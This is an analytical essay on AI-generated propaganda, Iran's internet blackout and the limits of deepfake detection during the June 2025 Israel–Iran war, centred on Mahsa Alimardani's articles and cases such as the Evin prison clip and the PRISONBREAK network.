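# Mahsa Alimardani on AI-generated media in the June 2025 Israel–Iran war

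## The war, the internet blackout and the people who could not check what they saw

Mahsa Alimardani researches information controls, the methods governments use to limit what people can read and publish, and works mainly on Iran. According to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence of abuses, Alimardani is its associate director of technology threats and opportunities and earlier led work on censorship and surveillance at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. The Oxford Internet Institute lists Alimardani as a part-time doctoral student. WITNESS also runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force (DRRF), launched in March 2023, which connects journalists and fact-checkers who have a suspicious clip with specialists in media forensics. The pilot had about 40 experts, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

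The twelve-day war began around dawn on 13 June 2025, when Israel bombed nuclear and military sites in Iran and killed senior generals and nuclear scientists. Iran answered with missiles and drones. Israel struck the headquarters of Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB, on 16 June. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran the next day, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. HRANA, the news agency of a US-based Iranian rights group, counted 1,190 dead in Iran. The Israeli military reported that 30 civilians and one off-duty soldier had died on the Israeli side, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

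A month later the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, published the central text, *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*. In it, Alimardani and Gregory (2025) argued that both sides had used AI-generated propaganda, that Iran's internet blackout had left people unable to check it, and that detection tools could not settle what was real. Sam Gregory is the executive director of WITNESS, which also put the point about blackouts to the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's decisions on content. In July 2026, during a second war, Alimardani published *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* with Afsaneh Rigot, the founder of the De|Center, a digital rights organisation. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) gave a rather different account of what Iranians had believed in June 2025.

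In these texts, synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has wholly or partly generated. A shallowfake is real footage that someone has lightly edited or given a false context, which requires no AI. Post hoc detection means examining a finished file for signs that AI made or altered it. Provenance is a record of how a file was made and changed. Metadata, a watermark or a fingerprint can carry this record. An information vacuum is a lack of timely, trusted information, and false material can fill the gap.

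### How Iran cut the connection

Iran's own government imposed the blackout. The Miaan Group, which monitors Iranian censorship, wrote the most detailed account, *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), with the VPN developer ASL19 and IODA, a project that measures internet outages. They combined traffic data from companies such as Cloudflare with usage figures from the makers of circumvention tools.

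Internet restrictions began at about 10:30 Tehran time on 13 June, and the communications ministry announced the same day that they were temporary. Several providers lost part of their traffic. A second round started late in the afternoon of 17 June and eased on the largest mobile networks before midnight. The near-total shutdown lasted from about 15:30 on 18 June until about 05:30 on 21 June, some 62 hours. Traffic and connectivity to the outside world fell by about 90%, and the Miaan Group thinks that what remained mostly served the state's own logistics and finances. Service returned first on a couple of networks and later on the big mobile operators, and reached expected levels on 25 June. A further blackout on 5 July lasted four hours.

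A government spokesperson justified the shutdown by citing cyberattacks on banks and saying that enemy drones relied on the internet. Ehsan Chitsaz, a deputy communications minister, weakened the drone argument by saying publicly that a drone Iran had shot down used its own satellite link.

In June 2025 the authorities used a new method, filtering traffic at the national border from a central system. During the protests of November 2019 the government had ordered each internet provider to withdraw its routes, the announcements that let the rest of the world's networks find Iranian ones. That took more than 24 hours, and monitors abroad could see it happening. This time the routes stayed up. The authorities tampered with the internet's address book (DNS) so that requests for blocked sites went to government pages. They let through only a short list of approved types of traffic, which shut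 out most VPNs. They also used deep packet inspection, which examines data as it passes, to break connections to forbidden sites even when the contents were encrypted.

Filtering of this kind let the government keep domestic services running. Since the early 2010s Iran has built a National Information Network, a state-controlled intranet for banking, government services and Iranian apps, and it stayed connected throughout. The name "stealth blackout" is slightly exaggerated, since IODA and Cloudflare both detected the drop on the afternoon it happened; only monitors that check routes or simple pings would have missed it. Phones in Tehran could still open Iranian apps and websites but not Google Maps, and some people fleeing the city got lost. Authorities also blocked the text-message codes that WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram send to confirm a new login, so many people moved to Iranian messaging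 apps, which the Miaan Group advises against using because of security flaws.

### The argument, and the man in Sattar Khan

Alimardani and Gregory build on this an argument about how people came to misjudge their own danger. It has four steps:

1. During the blackout Iranians had to rely "almost exclusively" on state news, which played down the bombing, called Israel's attacks ineffective and urged people to stay and carry on as usual.
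2. When the connection returned they met Israeli messaging, which described "precision strikes" in a war fought for the Iranian people's benefit.
3. They could not check either account, first because information was missing and then because propaganda had polluted what there was.
4. They therefore felt safer than they were.

None of these steps needs AI. A government could carry out the first with a television station and an internet filter, and a foreign ministry could carry out the second with a social media account. Alimardani and Gregory treat synthetic media as worsening an existing information crisis by giving people one more reason to doubt whatever got through.

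Their main evidence for the last step is one man's messages. He lives in Sattar Khan, a Tehran neighbourhood that Israel hit in the first wave of strikes, and he stayed when Israel called for evacuation. After some internet access returned on 21 June, he answered WITNESS on WhatsApp. He wrote that everything was good and that "Israel has nothing to do with us." He added that two nights earlier a strike on a nearby post of the Basij, a state paramilitary force, had accidentally hit the house next door, which was luckily empty. In his view, if the clerics did not kill people like him, Israel certainly would not.

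He was wrong about the risk. Days before, Israeli strikes had killed Parnia Abbasi, a 23-year-old poet, and her family in the same neighbourhood, and HRANA's list of dead children includes two teenagers from Sattar Khan, killed on 13 and 14 June. On 23 June the man sent WITNESS a video of smoke over Evin prison. Alimardani and Gregory write that by then he no longer knew what to believe or fear.

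To show the scale of the danger, they cite HRANA's count as of 25 June of at least 417 civilians killed and 2,072 injured. HRANA's final report counted 436 civilian and 435 military dead. It could not classify another 319 dead, so the civilian toll on its data lies between 436 and 755. The Iranian government gave a lower civilian count in July, when its spokesperson announced 1,062 deaths, 276 of them civilian, according to Shafaq News' *War toll in Iran* (2025). By any of these counts, the strikes killed hundreds of civilians, which is enough to support the point about "precision".

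The man's messages fit the argument less well than they first seem to. He knew about the bombing, including a miss that wrecked a house near him. He was wrong about whom Israel might hit, but his view was much closer to the Israeli account than to state television's. He expressed it just after the blackout lifted, when, according to the four-step argument, state news should have shaped his views. He may have picked up the idea before 18 June, while the internet was slow but working. Or he may have loathed the clerics so much that he assumed Israel was their enemy and not his.

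Many Iranians shared the idea. In September 2025, GAMAAN, a research foundation that surveys Iranians online, found that 63% of respondents agreed the war had been between Israel and the Islamic Republic, not the Iranian people (*Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War*, 2025). A belief that common probably grew out of views people held before the three-day internet blackout.

### Who depended on state news

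Reports from the time support the claim about reliance. In *Iran-Israel war*, published by the German broadcaster DW on 23 June, Holleis and Najdi (2025) wrote that news inside Iran came only from the government and its media. An Iranian in Germany who reached his mother in Tehran for a few minutes found that she "had no idea which parts of Tehran were hit". The Associated Press reported in *Iran's internet blackout leaves public in dark* (2025), published by MPR News, that state television and radio gave irregular updates on Iran and focused on the damage in Israel. HRANA found that state media offered no updates on sheltering or food safety. An Iranian journalist told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) that only large outlets aligned with the government could stay online.

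Still, "almost exclusively" is too strong. At the height of the shutdown, Psiphon, a tool for getting round censorship, connected about 1.5 million users, roughly a third of its normal number. They were under 2% of a country of more than 80 million, but such users passed news on. The Associated Press described people with a brief connection making calls on behalf of others and checking on their elderly parents. How much they could read is less certain. At Lantern, another such tool, the data reaching each device fell from 0.24 gigabytes on 12 June to 0.01 on 20 June, so connected users may not have been able to watch a video or load many pages.

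Satellite television is a bigger gap in the argument, because filtering internet traffic does not block satellite broadcasts. At least 70% of Iranian homes had a satellite dish as of 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. When GAMAAN asked people which media they had used most for war news, allowing two answers, 51% named social media, 43% named Iran International, a Persian-language channel in London that is hostile to the government, and 27% named the state broadcaster. These figures cover the whole war, not just the 62 hours that matter most here. GAMAAN also recruited its 30,372 respondents through Psiphon, so the sample favours people who know how to get round censorship, and weighting can only partly correct for that.

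There is little direct evidence on whether Iranians believed state television. The closest is a telephone survey of about 1,000 adults in September and October 2025, which Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025) ran for the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM) and reported in *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*. They asked about trust in "the authorities of the Islamic Republic", not in television. Because Iranians may hesitate to tell a stranger on the phone that they distrust the state, they also used a list experiment. Half the respondents heard a list of four groups, such as neighbours and journalists, and said only how many they trusted. The other half heard the same list with the authorities added. The averages were 1.346 and 1.787, and the difference of 0.441 implies that about 44% trust the authorities. A second list gave 46.5%. When asked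 directly, 51.5% said they trusted the authorities, so a few percent of respondents probably said this out of caution.

In the same CISSM survey, nine in ten respondents called Iran's missile attacks on Israel at least somewhat successful, and 85% said the same of the government's efforts to prevent shortages. These views were close to what state media had been telling them. GAMAAN's respondents, questioned in the same weeks, were far more critical, and 58% said the state had failed to protect the population. CISSM's sample came from landline telephones and GAMAAN's from VPN users, and each probably overrepresents a different kind of Iranian. Together, the surveys make it hard to generalise about what "Iranians" believed. Reassuring state news could well have worked as Alimardani and Gregory describe on the large minority, perhaps half, who trusted the authorities, though the man in Sattar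 Khan was evidently not among them.

There is also reason to doubt that false security was the usual result. Hundreds of thousands of people fled Tehran and other cities, according to International IDEA's *Israeli attacks on Iran kill at least 935 people* (2025). HRANA reported that unverified claims of radioactive contamination in eastern Tehran and of Israeli chemical warheads set off a rush to the north. In that case, the lack of reliable information produced too much fear, or at least fear of the wrong things. Not everyone who stayed did so because they felt safe. HRANA describes employers threatening to dismiss industrial workers for wartime absence, and a government directive ordering public employees back to their offices by the third day. A taxi from Tehran to Gilan, on the Caspian coast, cost about $160.

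### Disbelief and evacuation warnings

By July 2026 the explanation had changed. Alimardani and Rigot write that after decades of official lies, parts of the population were not convinced in June 2025 that the strikes were dangerous and killing civilians. Until they saw the consequences themselves, these people assumed the regime was exaggerating or inventing the death toll.

According to the 2025 article, state news falsely reassured people by playing down the devastation. Alimardani and Rigot later claim that people were falsely reassured because they rejected state news, believing it exaggerated the death toll. The two accounts require state media to have done opposite things. For their later claim, they link to the 2025 article, which contains nothing about Iranians who thought the toll was inflated.

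The death tolls the government published during the fighting favour the 2025 version. On 19 June its latest toll was 224 dead. The Associated Press, in a report that Airwars relayed, noted that the government had given no regular count and had played down casualties before. A day later, HRANA's parent organisation had counted 657 dead. Alimardani described state media in similar terms during the 2026 war, saying in the BBC's *What Iranians are being told about the war* that its narrative was one of victory and military strength. It was only on 24 June, the last day, that the health ministry announced 610 dead and called them all civilians, as Shafaq News' *Over 600 civilians killed in Iran during 12-day war with Israel* reported. That was a large exaggeration by the government's own July figure of 276. People had reason to doubt the ministry that day, but its announcement came too late to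 explain how anyone behaved during the bombing.

Both accounts can be true, of different people or different subjects. A government can boast about its air defences while showing the world its dead children, and a viewer who has learned to distrust it may discount both. Disbelief also had sources outside the state. New Lines Magazine described how right-wing Iranian influencers and pro-war outlets first presented the Evin strike as an attempt to free prisoners, then cast the dead as linked to the government after it emerged that at least 79 people had died. This reasoning resembles the Sattar Khan messages much more than trust in state television does. The 2026 explanation therefore fits the 2025 case better than the original one, though Alimardani and Rigot offer no survey or testimony to show how many people thought this way.

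They also argue that, with no trusted source, Iranians treated Israel's evacuation warnings as suspect by default, which raised the risk from the strikes that followed. The warnings themselves were poor. Some described parts of the city vaguely or wrongly, others came in the middle of the night, and Amnesty International called them "sinister and fear-inducing". But Israel issued them online through its Persian-language channels, and both the Associated Press and DW reported that the blackout kept most people from seeing them, so those people could not have disbelieved them. Distrust can explain behaviour up to 18 June and after 21 June, but between those dates the lack of a connection is enough to explain it.

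Alimardani and Rigot add that AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside real ones, so people had to guess whether a warning was real. Of the kinds of synthetic media in these articles, only fake alerts could get someone killed within the hour. Alimardani and Rigot give no example of a fake alert and no estimate of how many people received one.

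## How both states and their supporters used synthetic media

In their 2025 article, Alimardani and Gregory write that earlier wars in Armenia, Ukraine and Gaza produced many recycled images, fake live streams and clips of computer game footage. They argue that AI took disinformation in the twelve-day war to "an industrial level" and that it spread at an unprecedented pace. Their examples are a clip of the strike on Evin prison, synthetic videos of pro-Israel protests in Tehran, fake missile strikes on Tel Aviv, and pictures of downed Israeli F-35 fighters that Iranian state television broadcast.

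"Industrial" could mean that there were more fakes than before, that they came out faster, that they looked more real, or that governments themselves were using them. Some of these claims are better supported than others. The article gives examples but no counts, so testing the claim about volume requires figures from other sources.

### What Veo 3 changed

On 20 May 2025, 24 days before the first strikes, Google launched Veo 3, a model that turns a written prompt into a short video. According to *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* (Collins, 2025), it was the first Veo model that could also generate sound, such as street noise or dialogue. At first, Google offered it only to business customers and to subscribers of its Ultra plan in the United States. By 25 May, the OECD's AI incident monitor had an entry, *Google's Veo 3* (2025), that included expert warnings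 about disinformation but recorded no harm.

The harm came within a month. In *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting*, Chopra, Itthipongmaetee and Nass (2025) reported for the news agency AFP that GetReal, a company that detects manipulated media, had linked a wave of fake war videos to Veo 3. The videos showed wrecked Israeli aircraft and buildings, and Iranian missiles on a trailer. GetReal's co-founder Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley, pointed out that Veo 3 clips usually lasted eight seconds or combined several pieces of about that length. In CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say*, Farid said that a year earlier people could make a single fairly photorealistic image, and now they could make video with explosions that seemed to come from a handheld phone. Darren Linvill, who studies influence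 campaigns at Clemson University, thought people could have done the same with older technology, but not as cheaply, quickly or widely.

Veo 3 accounts for only part of what circulated. Two of the best-known fakes of ruined Israeli sites are older than the war. Atkinson (2025), in *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict*, traced a video of a wrecked Ben Gurion airport to an Instagram account that posted it on 27 May. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, traced the "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" video to 28 May. Neither source identified the tool used to make the video. Veo's share may also look larger than it was because many of its clips carried a visible logo, which made them easy to recognise.

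### Six seconds at the gates of Evin

Israel struck Evin prison on 23 June between 11:17 and 12:18, Tehran time. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025), which draws on 22 interviews, satellite images and verified videos, reports eight apparent impact sites, some of them hundreds of metres apart.

Meanwhile, a six-second black-and-white clip appeared online. It looks like security camera footage and shows the prison gates exploding just before the two-second mark. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted it on X with the words "Viva la libertad, carajo!" ("Long live freedom, damn it!"). DW's *Fact check* (2025) lists the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD among the outlets that showed or cited the clip and later deleted it. The New York Times told its readers that the footage appeared to be digitally manipulated.

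The best evidence against the clip is an old photograph of the same entrance, which DW found in a Persian-language Voice of America article from May 2023 and which probably came from an X post that January. In both the photograph and the clip, the same tiles are missing to the left of the gate and the same shrubs in the corner are bare. Photographs taken after the June strike show trees and bushes in full leaf. The Australian broadcaster ABC, in a report republished by NZCity as *Video of explosion at Iran's Evin Prison suspected of AI manipulation* (2025), noticed that the straight lines of a door wobble after the blast and that the footage is labelled "CAMERA 07" in English.

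GetReal and DW date the photograph to 2023, but Alimardani and Gregory write that the clip contained still images from an article published in 2021. Earlier publication of the photograph would explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it happened. DW's side-by-side comparison makes 2023 the better documented date. On either date, the photograph was at least two years old at the time of the bombing.

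Farid told ABC that the file's quality was too poor for proper forensic analysis or for GetReal's detection models. He thought it more likely than not that someone had used an image-to-video generator to animate the 2023 photograph. WITNESS's DRRF also concluded that the clip was probably AI-generated. The Carnegie article's description of the clip as "likely fake" fits both assessments. The low quality made the forgery harder to detect, because people expect security footage to look bad and compression destroys the traces that forensic software needs.

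Israeli bombs did destroy the main entrance, the one accurate detail in the clip. They also flattened the visitors' information building beside it during visiting hours. Iran's judiciary put the dead at 80, among them five social workers, the five-year-old son of one of them, and 13 young men doing their national service. Leila Jafarzadeh, who had gone to post bail for her husband, and Mehrangiz Imenpour, a 61-year-old artist who lived nearby, were also killed. Israel's military alleged that Iran ran intelligence operations from the prison, but Human Rights Watch found no evidence of a military target and called the attack an apparent war crime. Iranian authorities continued to hold the surviving prisoners in overcrowded, insect-infested facilities and refused to disclose where some of them were, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran detainees ill treated and disappeared after Israeli Evin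 prison attack* (2025).

The clip deceived viewers mainly by leaving out the clinic, the visitors and the wards. Viewers saw a gate blown open, which suggested liberation.

### PRISONBREAK

In July 2025 Alimardani and Gregory could establish that Saar had posted the clip and that it was probably fake, but not who had made it, so calling it "the Israeli clip" went slightly beyond their evidence. Clemson's researchers had told CBS News in June that a coordinated network was spreading some of the AI videos on X, but Linvill said it was not clear who was behind them.

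On 14 October, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025). The report described more than 50 fake X accounts, which the researchers named PRISONBREAK. Nearly all the accounts were created in 2023 but posted almost nothing until January 2025. They posted mostly during office hours in the Middle East, and at least three-quarters of their posts came from X's desktop version, which suggests that employees ran them from workstations.

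At 11:52, one account mentioned an explosion at Evin. Another posted the six-second clip at 12:05, while the strikes were reportedly still under way. From 12:36, 18 minutes after the last reported strike, the network told people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and assured them the area was safe.

Fittarelli and colleagues take the timing as a sign that the operators knew of the attack in advance. The clip alone is weak evidence for this, because the bombing had been going on for 48 minutes by 12:05 and animating an old photograph takes far less time. The researchers accept that a professional group could conceivably have worked that fast without warning, though they think it unlikely. The other material is harder to explain without advance knowledge. Four minutes after the clip, an account they link to the network with medium confidence posted an AI video of the prison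 burning. Within an hour of the last strike, the network had a professionally edited film calling on people to free the prisoners.

They conclude that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the operation, though they do not treat this as proved. They reject American involvement as the explanation despite rating its likelihood "medium-high", and consider any other government unlikely. GetReal traced the earliest copy of the clip to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society", not to X, but ABC's report gives no time for that post. If it came before 12:05, PRISONBREAK may have copied the clip, and the case for Israeli direction would depend more heavily on the network's other posts. Saar's post does not prove Israeli direction, because he could have shared the viral video without knowing where it came from.

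The calls to free the prisoners attracted almost no genuine engagement, except for the edited film, which had 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. Citizen Lab says the network failed to bring Iranians to the prison, which security forces took over that afternoon. The man in Sattar Khan did send WITNESS his video of the smoke with the message "They are trying to open Evin," but there is no evidence that he had seen the network's posts, and he could have reached the same conclusion from the choice of target.

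PRISONBREAK also used methods that need no AI. It fabricated a BBC Persian article about officials fleeing the country. In at least three cases, its accounts reposted other people's days-old videos of chants against Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as if they showed the accounts' own neighbourhoods. These shallowfakes appeared alongside AI-generated scenes of queues at cash machines, including one where a person's body blurs and loses its shape.

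Other pro-Israel fakes have no known link to the network. Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, reports in EDMO's *The First AI War* that it found an AI video of Iranians cheering "We Love Israel!" In December 2025 an X user was still offering "leaked footage" of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. *Scenes Do Not Show Israeli Attack on Iranian Sites* (Abo Marq, 2025) found that AI had generated three of the footage's four scenes.

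### Tel Aviv in ruins, and the F-35s that never fell

Iranian state-linked media distributed fakes under their own names. The Tehran Times, a state-affiliated English-language newspaper, posted "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" as breaking news and left it up after Factnameh debunked it and X users attached a correction. Fars News, Nour News and Shargh ran a compilation of Tel Aviv before and after the war in which nearly all the footage was AI-generated. Press TV published a fake missile strike with a cartoonish explosion, then quickly deleted it. Chopra and colleagues reported that another Tehran Times video, supposedly of a missile hitting Tel Aviv, still had the Veo watermark at the bottom.

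The longest-lived claim was that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35s. A picture of the wreckage, widely shown on state television, had a misplaced Star of David and untouched grass around the crash site. Factnameh ran it through a detection tool, which gave a 98% probability that AI had made it. State media also reported the capture of a female pilot, but Sadeghi, Howard and Lin (2025), in *Iranian State-Affiliated False Claims Tracker*, found that the image was a real photograph of a Chilean navy lieutenant from December 2021. State television withdrew the F-35 claim on 10 July, more than two weeks after the ceasefire, and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation".

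Both governments gave fakes official backing, but in different ways. Iranian outlets broadcast fakes that made their own side look strong. On the Israeli side, the only known official act is one minister's post, and the rest depends on Citizen Lab's attribution. Alimardani and Gregory discuss both sides without saying which produced more. The Israel Internet Association examined 592 fact-checks by 50 organisations and classified each false item by which side stood to gain. According to The Jerusalem Post, 72% of the items favoured Iran and 24% favoured Israel. Among AI-generated items, 90% favoured Iran, which would leave no more than a dozen or so that favoured Israel.

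The association is Israeli, which is a reason for some caution, though EDMO, a European fact-checking network, also found that most false stories exaggerated Iran's counter-attack. A bigger problem is that such a study can count only what fact-checkers had noticed. The study came out two weeks before Citizen Lab's report, and fact-checkers would tend to miss a covert network with few genuine readers. A story can also serve Iran without Iran being involved.

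### People who wanted views

Much of the pro-Iran material seems to have started with people who had no part in the war. Abrar, in *Videos made with Veo-3 circulate amid Iran-Israel Conflict claims*, traced one clip, of a soldier in rubble begging Iran to stop, to a TikTok account named "positivevideosonly389". VERA Files, in *Fact check video of Israeli soldier surrendering to Iran fake*, traced a similar clip to a YouTube channel called "Our.thoughts" and a TikTok user called "Jax Teller Motivation". These names suggest that the account owners wanted clicks rather than to support a cause, though neither fact-check shows what, if anything, the accounts earned.

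Some creators were fairly open about using AI. The Instagram account behind the Ben Gurion video mentions artificial intelligence in its description. On 18 June a creator posted a clip labelled "Big explosion in a city | ai video". Four days later other users passed it off as the American bombing of Iran's reactors, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*. People who reposted Veo clips cropped out the watermark or lost it when they resized the video. In these cases the deception came from the repost, and the video's creator may not have intended it.

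*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of mass-produced AI content, uses the term "synthetic citizen journalism" for fake phone footage of an explosion or disaster, made to look as if a witness had filmed it. The study's example is a clip of a nuclear-looking blast that users reshared as real footage from Iran. Another genre is the fake street interview. One such video on Instagram showed Iranians talking after the supposed fall of their government and wasn't properly labeled.

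A single clip could therefore pass from someone seeking views to a partisan and then to a state newspaper, each with a different motive. Carelessness also played a part. IWPR reports that major Israeli broadcasters aired old and AI-generated videos from social media during the wars of 2025 and 2026, and in one case presented flight simulator footage as the bombing of Iran. No study has measured how much of the AI material each group produced. The word "industrial" fits the low cost and volume of the output, but it also suggests central organization and ownership, which most of the output lacked.

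### Was it unprecedented?

Fact-checkers who worked through the war support the claim that something had changed. Factnameh, which began work in 2017, expected the usual old pictures on 13 June but found none, because Iranians were posting so much real footage of the first strikes. AI-generated material appeared within about a day, after Iran had fired back, and most of it showed damage in Israel. EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025) suggests this was because real images were scarce, as Israel had asked people not to share pictures of the places missiles hit. If so, the information vacuum that attracted the most AI fakes was in Israel, whereas Alimardani and Gregory's argument is about the one in Iran.

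In Europe, EDMO's members published 1,502 fact-checks in June 2025, 212 of them about the war. AI-generated content appeared in 147 of the 1,502, or 10%, a record at the time. Those 147 covered all subjects, but EDMO attributes the rise to the war and found that AI videos of the conflict spread more widely than any other false content that month.

Even so, most wartime fakes used real material out of context. This was true of more than 70% of the false items in the Israel Internet Association's sample, while about a fifth were AI-generated. In *Ballistic Fakes*, Ring describes AI as the leading tool for producing and manipulating such content, but notes that most of what misled people was still real footage with a false story attached. People passed off a 2009 hotel fire in China as a missile strike on Tel Aviv, and the 2003 American bombardment of Baghdad as attacks on both Israel and Iran.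 They also claimed that footage from the video game Arma 3 showed Iran shooting down an Israeli jet.

Old material could also appear at least as quickly as AI-generated material, because it already existed. The Evin clip came out within an hour of the first strike, which impressed Alimardani and Gregory. But an X user posted an old image announcing that Iran had launched missiles at Israel before anyone had confirmed a launch, and it drew 4.5 million views, according to an earlier *Fact-Check Dispatch* from Eurovision News Spotlight. Many of the AI videos were unrealistic, with gibberish on the Hebrew protest signs and cars that merged at junctions, though blurry copies hid many of these faults.

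In November 2023, Ram and Antebi (2023), in *Deep Fake in Swords of Iron*, reported that some researchers were already calling deepfakes in the Israel–Hamas war "unprecedented". The June 2025 record was itself soon passed. On the 26th day of the 2026 war, The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* reported that nearly half of the claims the outlet's fact-checkers had examined included AI visuals. That figure covers one team's caseload, so it is only roughly comparable with the fifth found across 50 organisations in 2025. Molden, Hay and Suheimat (2026), in *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, describe the same shift from misused footage to AI imagery, and found that Iranian state media had originated only a handful of 169 false claims. The 2025 article was right about the direction of change, though its superlatives have held up less well than the "warning" in its title.

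BBC Verify found that three AI videos had together drawn more than 100 million views across several platforms, according to BGR's *Israel-Iran Conflict Sees Massive Surge In Fake, AI-Generated Content*. This is the most quoted figure from June 2025, and it shows that synthetic war footage could reach a mass audience. It does not mean that 100 million people saw the videos, since one person can view them several times and some views may not come from people interested in the subject. When Fittarelli and colleagues examined 83 accounts that had reshared a post by the suspected PRISONBREAK ally, 70 looked like accounts for hire.

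View counts are even weaker evidence of belief. Someone may watch a video of a burning skyline because it is spectacular, or share it to mock it. Abrar's report that many users took the Veo clips for real is some evidence of deception, but it isn't based on a survey of viewers. View totals also don't show where people were watching. Few Iranians can have streamed these videos during the blackout, so the F-35 picture on state television probably reached more of them than the clips with enormous online audiences. Fakes may have encouraged the view, common in the CISSM survey, that Iran's missile attacks had at least partly succeeded, but so may the real missile strikes on an apartment building in Bat Yam, an oil refinery and a hospital.

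## Why detection could not settle what was real

Alimardani and Gregory base much of their case about detection on a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street, in the Tajrish district of Tehran. By their account, Iranian state media circulated the video on 15 June 2025, and it showed a bombed six-storey apartment building, wrecked cars and burst water pipes. The strike and the civilian deaths were confirmed, but it was harder to tell whether the video was real. Someone had filmed it off a screen playing CCTV footage, so it had no metadata. Some of the DRRF's tools found signs of generative AI, and its experts pointed to physical inconsistencies. BBC Verify and Hany Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery. Alimardani and Gregory call the case unresolved.

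Journalists had probably settled whether the Tajrish footage was real three weeks before the article came out. On 3 July state television aired CCTV footage of a 15 June strike in Tajrish, according to The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025). The 12-second clip shows two blasts about a second apart, one on a building and one that throws cars into the air at a junction. Iran reported that the strike killed 18 people. Some social media users called the footage AI-generated. In a 4 July report that Airwars translated, BBC Persian confirmed the footage by comparing it with pictures taken just after the strike and during later repairs. Factnameh also judged it genuine, according to Sinaiee's *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll* (2025).

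It isn't certain that this is the Borhan Street video. The day, the district, the burst water main and the argument about AI all match. But Alimardani and Gregory write that the clip circulated on the day of the strike, and their WITNESS colleagues Wojciak and anlen (2025) write in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that the DRRF received it in June. If there were two recordings, the one from Borhan Street may still be in doubt. If there was only one, which seems more likely, the tools that found AI were probably wrong, and the Carnegie article described the case as unresolved even though the BBC had resolved it on 4 July.

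Whether a strike happened and whether a file is a genuine recording of it are separate questions. Witnesses, hospitals and satellite images can establish that a strike happened without any video. A man who saw the Tajrish explosion told the state news agency IRNA, in an interview that Airwars relayed, that he understood why people thought the film was AI, but that the bodies and the wounded could not be imaginary. The bombing at Evin was real, even though the clip of it was probably fake. In 2026 people shared the genuine Tajrish footage as film of a new attack, and NewsMeter's *Israel airstrikes in Iran destroy busy traffic junction* traced it back to June 2025 with a reverse image search. Even a perfect AI detector would only have confirmed that the video was real, not that it was being shared with the wrong date.

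The BBC's method provides strong evidence, but a forger could fool it by animating a photograph of the real place, as someone probably did with the Evin gate. The resulting video will match the location. Investigators told WITNESS that people can now fabricate a plausible location, according to its *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2025).

### What a detector measures

A typical post hoc detector is a classifier trained to separate real files from the output of known AI generators by statistical traces, such as patterns in the noise or textures that cameras rarely produce. It scores each new file and reports it as AI if the score is above a threshold. Other tools check whether a speaker's lips match the sound, or compare a voice with verified recordings of the same person. All of these tools work only if the traces survive in the file, and a classifier also works only if they resemble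 those in its training data.

Many tools handle only one format, so an image detector can't check a voice message. Wojciak and anlen report that many detectors are designed to analyse faces, which makes them ineffective on explosions, fires and footage shot at night. This limitation applied to both the Evin and Borhan Street clips.

Compression hampered analysis of the Evin clip, and it is a problem for most files on social media. Someone filmed the Borhan Street footage off a monitor, which discards more detail and adds the marks of a second camera. Low resolution prevented the DRRF from reaching a conclusion about a video of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks.

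An AI detector may miss a cut made by hand, and it won't identify a shallowfake. It may also mistake harmless edits for signs of AI. In Georgia, a tool labelled a video used in a case against protesters as AI because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle. Human experts corrected the result. A compilation can also mix real and generated scenes, so no single verdict on the whole file is right. Full Fact asked Farid and another specialist, Dr Lyu, about a set of supposed CCTV clips of Israeli attacks, and both thought the third clip was probably real.

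Audio detection tools do worse in languages missing from their training data. DRRF experts had this problem with Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, and sometimes could not catch a tool's mistakes because they didn't know the language themselves. A native Spanish speaker trained in linguistics helped confirm that a recording of former Bolivian president Evo Morales was authentic. This limit matters much more for leaked phone calls than for the CCTV clips that Alimardani and Gregory discuss.

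### What a score of 73% means

Alimardani and Gregory's last complaint is that users cannot evaluate a confidence score such as "a 73 percent likelihood" without knowing how reliable the detection tool is and whether it tests for the right kind of manipulation.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips. Someone runs it on 1,000 clips.

| | If 30% are fake | If 5% are fake |
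|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 300 | 50 |
| Fakes the tool flags | 240 | 40 |
| Real clips the tool flags | 70 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 240 of 310, about 77% | 40 of 135, about 30% |

The tool is equally good in both columns, but its flags are much less reliable in the second because there are many more real clips for it to flag by mistake. A fact-checker who examines only suspicious videos may be closer to the first column. A platform that scans every upload, or a person who tests whatever appears in a feed, may be closer to the second.

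The same arithmetic applies to a score. If developers tuned their tool on a test set with equal numbers of real and fake clips, so that 73% of the clips scoring 73% were fake, that score corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. Where only 5% of clips are fake, the odds before any test are 1 to 19. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 7, or a probability of about 12%. Where 30% are fake, the same score gives about 54%. Many tools' scores may not be probabilities at all, but numbers that rise as the model detects more of the patterns it associates with AI.

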